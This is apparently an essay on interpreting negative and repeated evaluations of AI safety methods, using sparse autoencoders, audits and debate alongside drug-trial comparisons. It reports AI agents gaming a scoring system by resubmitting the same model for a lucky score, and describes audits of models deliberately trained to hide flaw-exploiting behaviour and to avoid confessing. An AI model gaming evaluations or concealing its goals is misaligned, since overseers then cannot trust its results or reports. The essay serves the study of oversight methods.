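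A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were tested. If about half the 3,850 prompts were harmful, the standard error on an AUROC of 0.95 would be around 0.004. In this respect the experiment was much stronger than the antidepressant trial in which sertraline failed. However, the prompts contained only two new jailbreaks, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar jailbreaks in general than their number suggests.

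The experiment also included an established method that clearly succeeded, which the antidepressant trial lacked. The linear probe's score shows that the activations contained the information and that a good detector could do well on the test. But the score was so high that SAEs had almost no room to improve on it. They could have passed only by coming close to it, and on new prompts they generally fell short.

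It is less clear that a good SAE should have passed. An SAE computes its features from the activation alone, so they cannot contain more information about a prompt than the activation does. Researchers hoped the features would present that information in a form that generalised better. After seeing the results, Smith and colleagues were unsure whether even an ideal SAE would do this. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case an SAE could represent those concepts faithfully and still fail the test. Alternatively, the SAEs might have missed the relevant concepts, or represented the misleading patterns just as clearly as the useful ones. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, some of which suggest a basic limit of the method and others a fault that better training might fix.

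SAEs did help the team check the data. One of the features that best separated the two training datasets seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this clue and others before training the final detectors. Removing them probably helped the linear probe too, so the reported comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

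### A parallel study on 113 datasets

A single task might have suited SAEs badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and logically valid inferences. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B and SAEs that the DeepMind team had released.

The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary classification methods would improve performance. For each task, they picked whichever method did best on validation data and then measured its accuracy on separate test data, so they couldn't try many SAEs and report whichever one happened to do best on the test. With plenty of clean, balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

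SAEs seemed more likely to help when data were poor, so the researchers tried training on as few as two examples, making one class rare, and mislabelling up to half the examples. On average, SAE probes brought no improvement in any of these conditions. They also tended to do worse than ordinary logistic regression (the standard way to train a linear probe) on eight tasks where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples. In one task, an SAE feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the feature responded to the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room.

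An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset when they used each feature's highest value across the whole prompt instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline still used only the last token. They then built a probe that could also use the whole prompt, and the share fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent SAE wins had come from limiting the baseline to the last token.

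The same thing happened with data checking. The researchers used one SAE feature to find that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset had the wrong label, and another to find that AI-written texts in a second dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. They could also find both problems with logistic regression once they knew how to use it. But on the mislabelled sentences, the SAE feature was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the same faulty labels.

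Kantamneni and colleagues called their study a "single rigorously evaluated datapoint" and did not reject SAEs as a whole. They acknowledged that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might improve probing only a little. They also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Any real improvement was too small to detect clearly with 113 datasets.

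### Why the DeepMind team changed course

Smith and colleagues described their own probing results as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They thought no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs. They based their decision to pivot on the wider record.

Three other groups had also found that SAEs fell short. Kantamneni and colleagues had studied probing, Farrell and colleagues had tried to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and Wu and colleagues had tested concept detection and steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept. There were few positive results with proper baselines, and most came from narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). The team argued that if SAEs were a major advance, researchers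 should not have found it so hard to identify important tasks on which SAEs outperformed other methods.

The team also knew of faults in SAEs unrelated to these tests. Features often fail to respond to text that contains their concept, and weak responses can be impossible to interpret. A feature for a specific concept can also absorb part of a more general one, so that the general feature does not respond in cases the specific one covers. The team doubted that researchers could fix all of these faults.

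The team concluded from this that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so. It thought that the field's large investment in SAEs had made sense mainly because they might transform interpretability, and that the field was now probably investing too much. The team deprioritised fundamental SAE research "for the moment" and turned to other projects, including comparing the internals of different models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive.

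The team that ran the test did not advise everyone to stop working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It said it might return to them if it found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if there was significant progress on their core faults. It encouraged other researchers to work on those faults and cited Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful example, in which a modest change to the training loss seemed to reduce feature absorption substantially.

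### Was this abandonment after a single evaluation?

The team kept SAEs among its tools and named circumstances in which it would return to SAE research, so the decision was not abandonment. Nor was it a response to a single evaluation. The team published its results in enough detail for others to dispute them, and documented its decision well compared with the drug developers who kept their reasons confidential. However, its conditions for a return were vague. The team did not say how much progress on the core faults would be enough, or which test would measure it, so two people could disagree about whether the same later evidence met the conditions.

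The studies were also not fully independent. Two members of the DeepMind team co-authored the 113-dataset study, and a third co-authored the study on removing knowledge. Researchers who work together may choose similar tasks and make similar mistakes. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from other developers.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose SAEs had a 25% chance of being a major advance, and each study had 50% power and a 5% false-positive rate. One failure lowers the chance to 14.9%, as before, and four independent failures lower it to 2.5%. If all four studies shared a flaw that made them succeed or fail together, they would count as only one, and the chance would stay at 14.9%. The real figure would be somewhere between 2.5% and 14.9%, and closer to 2.5% if the studies' tasks and methods were different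 enough.

The argument from missing successes also has a weakness, because few researchers had tested SAEs on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues found few convincing successes on such tasks in the literature, but they also knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed on one. Much of the lack of successes that worried the DeepMind team may have arisen because researchers had spent their time improving reconstruction error instead.

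The team could stop prioritizing SAEs without showing that they were useless. Its researchers could work on only a few things at once, so SAEs had to look better than the alternatives. A method with a modest but real benefit can lose that comparison. This could harm the field if other groups treat one team's choice of projects as a finding that the method does not work.

Marks made a similar distinction in his reply. He thought people who had counted on exhaustive and accurate lists of concepts should revise their views a great deal. He had less to revise because he had treated SAEs as a form of clustering loosely connected to the model's mechanisms. He still saw a use for them where researchers cannot collect data that isolate the concept they care about. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had used SAE features to stop a classifier of people's professions from relying on gender, without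 any examples labelled by gender. A much simpler technique, deleting certain words, later worked well on the same task. Marks said this made him less confident that the SAE method would succeed on harder problems, although he still thought it could in principle.

### Known and unknown concepts

Another reader of the DeepMind report objected that the experiment had tested for the wrong thing. The researchers started with a human definition of harmful intent and looked for it inside the model, but SAEs are attractive because they may reveal the concepts the model itself uses, which need not match ours. Peng and colleagues developed a broader version of this defence in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

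They argue that SAEs are weak at acting on known concepts but strong at discovering unknown ones. In probing, steering and removing knowledge, the researcher names a concept at the start. Many other methods can also use that information, so SAEs face strong competition. In discovery, the researcher has a question and looks for the concept that answers it. That concept may already be familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not know that surprising headlines attract more readers.

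Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses, which Movva, one of the paper's lead authors, had developed with colleagues. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts such as news headlines, selects the features that predict an outcome such as clicks, and asks a language model to describe each feature. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from several alternatives, including simply prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

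The other main example comes from Anthropic, where Lindsey and colleagues used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model was planning its rhyme. The researchers then confirmed this by intervening in the model's activity.

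An unreliable feature can still be useful for discovery, because researchers can test the hypothesis it suggests without using the feature. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, researchers can label which headlines are about protests and check whether those attract more readers. A detector of harmful prompts has no such second step, so every harmful prompt that its features miss is an error.

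The distinction fits the evidence well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after most of the results were in. Their position paper sorts existing studies and adds no new experiment, so the defence of SAEs needs a new test, just as gefitinib needed the IPASS trial. The defence does have some earlier support, since the DeepMind team had already reported that SAEs were useful for exploring data and unexplained behaviour.

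Peng and colleagues have made a reasonable case for SAEs as a research tool, but their defence does not restore the larger claim that attracted many safety researchers, that SAEs could give a complete list of a model's true concepts. If SAEs had found those concepts, harmful intent should have been one of them or a simple combination of them, unless the model does not use such a concept at all. The failure to detect it therefore counts against the hope of a complete list, even if SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses. This matters for safety because researchers can use an incomplete list to discover that a model has a hidden goal, but not to show that it has none.

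They acknowledge two opposing objections. Some researchers may think the most important problems involve known concepts, so success at discovery would not justify more work on SAEs. Others may think the distinction is too strict, since SAEs also have some encouraging results on known concepts, particularly when researchers take cost into account.

### Testing the claim on models with hidden behaviour

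Auditing is a natural test of the discovery claim because an auditor has to find out what is wrong with a model without knowing in advance what to look for. Peng and colleagues list it among their suggested uses. Early results were promising. In an exercise at Anthropic, researchers used SAEs to help uncover a hidden goal that their colleagues had trained into a model. But they also had access to training data that included suspicious documents, and some of their success may have come from using SAEs as a sophisticated search engine.

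Two larger tests in 2026 went worse for SAEs. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about the behaviour. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with its best tool, which had a second AI system write many opening passages for the model to continue. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

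The SAE tool's poor result may be partly due to the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues that the agent ignored, lost among irrelevant details or failed to turn into a hypothesis. The SAE tool also showed features from 50 generic prompts, which might never have triggered a behaviour that appears only in special situations. But the prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because another tool, in which a trained language model describes activations in words, also used 50 generic prompts and beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

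Anthropic's May 2026 test also included a rival method for interpreting activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method, in which one language model describes an activation in words and a second rebuilds the activation from that description. Like an SAE, the method needs no labelled concepts, but it produces sentences instead of a list of features.

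The researchers compared the two methods on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Reward models are the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One of the supposed flaws was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. An AI agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew about the flaws and was exploiting them.

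SAEs did not reliably raise the agent's success rate in any setup. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the concept that connected them. With the new method, the agent could find the connection even without access to the model's training data. This makes it less likely that the agent or the activations caused the SAEs' failure.

The comparison was not entirely equal. The new method started from a copy of the model under investigation, so it already contained some information from the documents that had shaped the model's motive. The SAE was trained only on generic text. In an earlier Anthropic study, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included those documents and failed with one whose data did not. But an auditor who does not know what is wrong with a model cannot be sure of including the right documents, so this is a practical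 limitation of SAEs as well as a possible unfairness in the test.

These results weaken the discovery claim where it matters most for safety. They largely don't affect it in the study of headlines, speeches or medical records, where researchers can easily check each hypothesis. The results also come from AI agents working alone, and a skilled person might make better use of the same features.

### What laboratories have done with SAEs since

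The Google DeepMind team stood by its decision in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the team had thought SAEs useful, but not useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them. The team still considered them powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but it recommended building a suitable dataset instead when researchers already know what they want to study. It also noted that SAEs had not beaten a simpler method of steering in an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

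The team was more critical of how it had worked in 2024. It thought it had made serious tactical errors by trying to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity, since nobody knew how much a particular improvement mattered. It had learned much more from practical tests. By then it had also given up the broader aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks, so its move away from SAEs was part of a larger change in strategy.

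In the same month, the team released a new collection of SAEs for every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). The collection includes versions finetuned for chat models and uses a form of the Matryoshka training that the team had singled out in March. The team repeated that it had deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, but hoped that others would find them useful. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) attributed the release to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour.

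A drug company that stops developing a compound rarely manufactures an improved version and gives it away. The release made it much easier for other researchers to continue working on sparse autoencoders, and for the DeepMind team to return to them. It did not mean that the team had returned, and the announcement included no new result on the harmful-intent task.

Anthropic also kept SAEs while looking for something better. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs and related tools taught the company a great deal, but that their output is complex and has to be interpreted. Anthropic used the paper's new method in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The new method also has a serious fault, which is that its descriptions sometimes include false details, so the researchers checked its suggestions with other techniques.

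Other researchers still build on SAEs. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (July 2026) uses sparse features as a common set of variables for auditing and comparing several models.

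## Does it help that AI evaluations are cheaper to repeat?

Researchers could test sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets because training a probe takes so little computing, whereas no drug developer could run 113 trials of one compound. Repeating an evaluation makes it less likely that a working method will be rejected because of bad luck. But repetition doesn't help a method that failed because the test was unsuitable, and it gives a useless method more chances to pass.

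### The price of a second test

Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of drug trials in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, using data that included thousands of contracts between 2000 and 2018. The average phase 2 trial enrolled 235 patients at $58,618 each, or about $13.8 million in total. The average phase 3 trial enrolled 630 patients at $53,180 each, or about $33.5 million. Companies often run several trials in a phase, so they spent an average of $21.0 million on phase 2 and $89.3 million on phase 3.

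The cost of a clinical trial depends heavily on its size. *From Signal to Certainty*, an article on drugs for chronic lung disease, gives a median of about $19 million for a pivotal trial (one that supports an application for approval). Trials with 100 patients or fewer cost $5.9 million, and those with over 1,000 can cost up to $77.2 million. Trials are expensive even when several drugs share clinics and procedures, as in a platform trial. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* estimates that adding a drug to a platform for the nerve disease ALS costs $21.2 million and takes 37 months.

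The best-documented costs of testing a safety method come from an experiment in which AI agents invented and tested ways of training models to behave better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used each method to train small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and tested roughly 150 methods. Each method therefore took an average of at most about 1.6 hours of agent time, which comes to less than $7 at the reported $4 an hour. With GPU rental included, the total should be comfortably under $20.

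| Test | Size | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 trial | 235 patients | 34 months for the whole phase | $13.8 million |
| Phase 3 trial | 630 patients | 38 months for the whole phase | $33.5 million |
| One training method on a small open model | about 200 examples per benchmark | 1 to 2 hours | $20 |

The $20 pays for running an evaluation that already exists. Designing a new one takes human work, and Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, two weeks of one person's work costs $12,000. That is less than a thousandth of the cost of a phase 2 trial, but 600 times the cost of rerunning an existing evaluation.

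### Where evaluations are expensive

Evaluations are cheapest to repeat on a small open model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the price of running models on three benchmarks, in science questions, mathematics and software engineering, between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. But the price of running the best model available at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models grew larger and wrote more text before answering.

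If both trends continued, an evaluation that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 next year on a model of the same ability, and $300 to $1,800 on the best model available by then. Repeating last year's test on last year's model keeps getting cheaper, but this helps only while results about that model still matter. The software engineering estimates rest on few data points, though some single runs of that benchmark already cost thousands of dollars. Gundlach and colleagues warn that expensive evaluations slow research down, because each round of feedback takes more time and money.

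Agents, which work through long tasks using tools, are particularly costly to evaluate. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) describes 21,730 agent runs over nine models and nine benchmarks for a total of about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. But putting one frontier model through the GAIA benchmark for AI assistants can cost $2,829, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The same article cites a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks, depending on how testers set up the agent.

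To test whether a new monitoring method interferes with an agent's ordinary work, a team could run GAIA three times with the method and three times without it, for about $17,000. That is a noticeable expense for a university group, but a phase 2 trial costs about 800 times as much.

Larger models also allow fewer attempts in the same time. When Chen and colleagues set 12 agents to work for a week on a model with 72 billion parameters, the agents got 227 submissions scored, about one for every nine agent-hours. Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to take even longer, since some kinds of bad behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

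### A trial with 153 novices

More GPUs do not speed up a study with human participants. The clearest example of such a study tested whether AI models are dangerous, not whether a safety method works, but testing safety methods that rely on human judgement involves much the same practical difficulties. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet. The participants came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and attempted five tasks involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing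 cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The test had much less statistical power than planned. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and had chosen a sample size that would give 90% power. Because so few people succeeded, power was only about 36% if AI doubled the odds of success, and 73% if it tripled them. By the standard formula, 80% power to detect a doubling would require around 315 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

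The other measurements leaned towards a benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A model fitted afterwards to all the tasks together gave an estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with a modest benefit or none, and makes a very large one unlikely.

The trial cost $1.9 million, about a seventh of the price of a phase 2 drug trial, and took a team of four more than a year. AI companies launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of laboratory work. One researcher on the trial has since argued that such studies will never fit into a company's release schedule, and proposed running them about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies use for each model. In his experience, skilled staff are harder to find than money. A repeat should be somewhat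 easier, since the design exists and adding another AI model costs little once the participants are there.

A larger repeat would fix the low statistical power, but other weaknesses would remain. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failing experiment can help a model diagnose it. If novices in the real world would learn to use the models better than the participants did, enrolling 600 more people on the same terms would only give a more precise estimate of how much the models help less skilled users.

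### What more runs can settle

In the first section's example (a 25% chance of working, 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate), one negative result left a 6.6% chance that the method works. A working method would fail five independent tests of this quality only about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵), so five negatives lower the chance that it works to about 0.01%. No drug developer could afford to run enough trials to be that certain.

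This calculation holds only if each test uses new examples as well as a new training run. Retraining a model and testing it on the same 200 questions averages out random variation in training, but if those questions happened to favor the baseline, they will favor it in every repeat.

Pooling results can also reveal an effect that each test was too small to detect. Chen and colleagues checked that the winning method for each of their ten problems had not damaged the model's general abilities. On a 200-prompt instruction-following benchmark, all ten models' scores fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Every drop was within the margin of error, so all ten methods passed the check. By chance alone, ten independent scores would all fall about once in 1,000 times. These scores were not fully independent, because some shared a baseline model, but it is still hard to believe that none of the methods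 did harm. Chen and colleagues say the check could rule out a collapse in ability but could not show that ability was unchanged.

### What more runs cannot settle

Now suppose that the test may be blind, meaning that its design would make even a working method fail. (This has nothing to do with blinding in medicine, where patients do not know which treatment they are getting.) Compactin's test in rats was blind in this sense. Let b be the chance that the test is blind and n the number of times a team runs it. If a blind test fails everything, the chance that a method works after n negative results is

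p[b + (1 − b)(1 − power)ⁿ] / {p[b + (1 − b)(1 − power)ⁿ] + (1 − p)[b + (1 − b)(1 − α)ⁿ]}

The table uses the same figures as before, with b set at 30% for illustration. The last column assumes that the team designs a new test each time and that each design has an independent 30% chance of being blind.

| Negative results | Sound test, repeated | Possibly blind test, repeated | New design each time |
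|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 10.6% | 0.7% |

Repeating a test that may be unable to detect a working method five times lowers the chance that the method works only from 13.2% to 10.6%. The chance even starts to rise slowly after the third negative result. Even a useless method should occasionally pass a sound test by luck, so a long unbroken run of failures suggests that something is wrong with the test.

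Someone who still believes in the method after one failure should therefore prefer a new test design to a repeat of the old one. If the method works and has just failed, there is a 68% chance that the test was blind, so the method would pass a repeat of the same test only about 25% of the time, compared with 56% (0.7 × 0.8) for a redesigned test. In practice the advantage is probably smaller, because a team that redesigns its own test tends to keep the same model or the same idea of success, along with any flaws in them.

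An update on Princeton University's agent leaderboard shows how much a redesign can matter, although it concerns a model's ability and not a safety method. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published research. The Princeton team first ran Claude Opus 4.5 on it with the team's own agent software. The same model did far better with software built on Anthropic's Claude Code, especially after the team corrected some grading errors by hand. Princeton's *HAL* page now lists the benchmark as solved. More runs with the original software would have made the estimate more precise, but the score would still have been too low.

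### When a retest pays

Under the rule from the first section, a retest is worth running when the chance of recovering a working method, times the value of that method, exceeds the cost of the retest. After one failure on a test with a 30% chance of being blind, the chance of recovery is 3.4% for an exact repeat (13.2% × 25%) and 7.4% for a redesigned test (13.2% × 56%).

An exact repeat that costs $20 is justified if a working method would be worth at least $600. A redesign that costs $12,000 is justified if the method would be worth at least about $160,000. A drug developer repeating a $13.8 million phase 2 trial, with the same odds as the exact repeat, would need a drug worth more than $400 million, even before paying for phase 3.

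So a team with a cheap evaluation should usually repeat it once, with new examples, before trying anything more complicated. If the method fails again, a third run has only a 0.7% chance of recovering it, compared with 5.9% for a redesign. A redesign is then worth its cost if a working method would be worth at least about $200,000, which is less than a year of one researcher's time at $150 an hour. Many safety methods would be worth that much if they worked, though their value is much harder to estimate than a drug's sales.

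A pass on the retest shouldn't settle whether the method works either. Even on a test known to be sound, one failure followed by one pass leaves the method with a 53% chance of working. A second pass raises that to 95%, and the third test costs $20, so there is little reason to skip it.

### Automated researchers

AI agents can now do much of this repetition. Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, deferring to a user's mistaken belief, and complying with harmful requests that use a jailbreak. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the results so far, picked a method and wrote a short paper describing it. A second AI model checked the code and blocked any method that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model,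 and a separate evaluator scored it on three to five benchmarks.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to a perfect score, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 closes a fifth. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, about 0.32 in this example. It fell to zero if the result on any benchmark did not improve, so an agent could not win by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

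The agents produced 1,601 methods. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all also appeared in conversations where another AI model tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the problems, and gave each researcher up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents could learn from each result and try again, while each human idea got one implementation, trained three times. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Some of those ideas might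 have done better with other settings, just as gemtuzumab did at another dose.

When evaluations are easy to repeat, losing any one method matters less, since an agent will soon try something similar. But a large number of runs can also hide the fact that a test cannot detect whether some methods work. The limit of 30 minutes on one GPU left little room for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, so the agents rarely tried it. The experiment provides almost no evidence about methods that need days of training, and 10,000 more runs under the same limit would not change that.

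Many of the 1,601 methods also relied on the same idea. Of the methods for reducing a model's tendency to give way to mistaken users, 98% trained the model on its own better answers. Of those for reducing power seeking, 95% taught it to prefer one answer over another. The agents had read the same literature and could see each other's results, so they tended to miss the same things.

All of this depends on having benchmarks for the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on research tasks that lack clear measures and are hard for people to check, agents may make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, leaving everyone confident in a wrong answer. Agreement between runs doesn't protect against an error that every run repeats.

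### Testing until something passes

A useless method that has a 5% chance of passing each test will pass at least one of 20 independent tests about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The same calculation applies to the 20 subgroups of a failed drug trial. On average, the method needs 20 attempts to pass once. Twenty evaluations at $20 each cost $400, while 20 phase 2 trials would cost $276 million, an expense that alone stops most developers from trying.

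If the method has a 25% chance of working and passes a single planned test, the chance that it works rises to 84%. If the team was prepared to run 20 tests and report any success, a reported pass raises the chance only to 34%. Readers who see only the successful run cannot tell which figure applies.

Some of Chen and colleagues' agents found this strategy by themselves. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmitting was the only form of cheating that got a method into the top three for its problem, and it did so once, with a method that was already good.

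Selection can inflate a result even when no one cheats. If 150 equally good methods have independent random errors in their scores, the highest score will be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason to treat their agents' best scores with caution.

One remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the main outcome, sample size, number of runs and planned analysis before seeing the results, so that nobody can choose them later to suit the data. In the novice trial, for example, among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, those with AI did significantly better at growing cells (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). A team free to choose its main outcome afterwards could have used this result to announce that AI helps novices in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome,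 and they reported that first.

Preregistration can allow changes. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success in producing the virus after the laboratory work had ended but before they learned which participants had used AI, so they could not have picked a threshold to favour either group.

The other standard remedy is to demand stronger evidence when there are more tests. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold for each is 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. In the novice trial, correcting for the four individual tasks that Hong and colleagues compared would lower the threshold to 1.25%, and the cell-growing result would not meet it.

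A stricter threshold also makes it easier to miss a method that works. A test with 80% power at the 5% level has only about 41% power at 0.25%, and restoring 80% takes 1.9 times as many examples. That could mean hundreds more patients in a drug trial, but may mean only another hour of computing for an evaluation on an open model. A team whose test is quick to run can therefore usually guard against both errors.

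A team can also choose its best method on one set of tests and then try it once on another. Chen and colleagues chose among the leading methods with an unseen benchmark and kept the provoked conversations for the final test. Their agents also had to finish the paper describing each method before training began, so they couldn't invent a rationale to fit the score. These safeguards work only if the team counts every attempt, including informal ones made before it wrote the plan.

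## Does a result still hold when the models change?

A drug company can make the same compound ten years after testing it. The patients will be different people, but their bodies will work in much the same way, so doctors can usually still rely on the old trial. A safety method has to run on a particular model, and that model will soon be replaced by a stronger one. Researchers often care most about how the method will perform on models that nobody has built yet. A negative or positive result can therefore be correct for the models a team tested and wrong for their successors.

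Debate is a good case for studying this problem because AI models are part of the method. Researchers have tested it since 2022 with conflicting results. The details of those tests do not support the idea that debate always worked and the early tests missed it, though a reader might conclude this from the dates and verdicts alone.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In the usual version, two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a question over a few rounds. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and picks an answer. Each debater has an incentive to point out flaws in the other's answer, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. If developers then use the verdicts as a training reward, honest argument should be the best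 way to win.

The proposal also gives a reason to expect debate to improve along with the models. When Alice and Bob train against each other, each improvement in one gives the other a harder opponent. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, add that debates between stronger models should produce more accurate verdicts, provided that models get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them. If this is right, a failure with weak debaters is only slight evidence about strong ones. That makes debate harder to refute, since its supporters can always blame the current models, but researchers can still check whether verdicts become more accurate as debaters get stronger.

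Researchers compare debate with the judge answering alone and with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. In many experiments, the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, while in "open" consultancy it picks the answer itself. A consultant that is often wrong can mislead the judge, so debate can beat consultancy without improving on the judge's unaided answers.

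### Early tests, from 2022 to 2024

The first of these tests involved no AI debaters. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Then 194 online workers chose between the answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. In different rounds they saw the story alone, with quotations the writers had picked, or with both the quotations and the arguments. Workers were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments.

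One possible explanation was that the two sides never replied to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per decision. When the judges had little incentive to abstain, they answered correctly 74.8% of the time without any arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not significant.

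Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped, but they had changed the setup so that only the debaters could read the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate helped in the 2023 study when the debaters were skilled people, but not when the debaters were GPT-4.

AI debaters produced gains the following year. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the story from the judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They made their debaters more persuasive by having another model choose the best of several versions of an argument. Judges tended to be more accurate when the debaters were better at winning. Arnesen and colleagues later trained models to debate. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, team member Julian Michael said that debate was the only method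 they tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

When the judge cannot see the story, debaters can help just by quoting it. Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate would also help a judge who lacked ability instead of information. They used nine tasks of 128 questions each, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and four models as judges. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. On the tasks with a hidden article, it also beat the judge answering alone, except with Gemma 7B, the weakest of the four, as judge.

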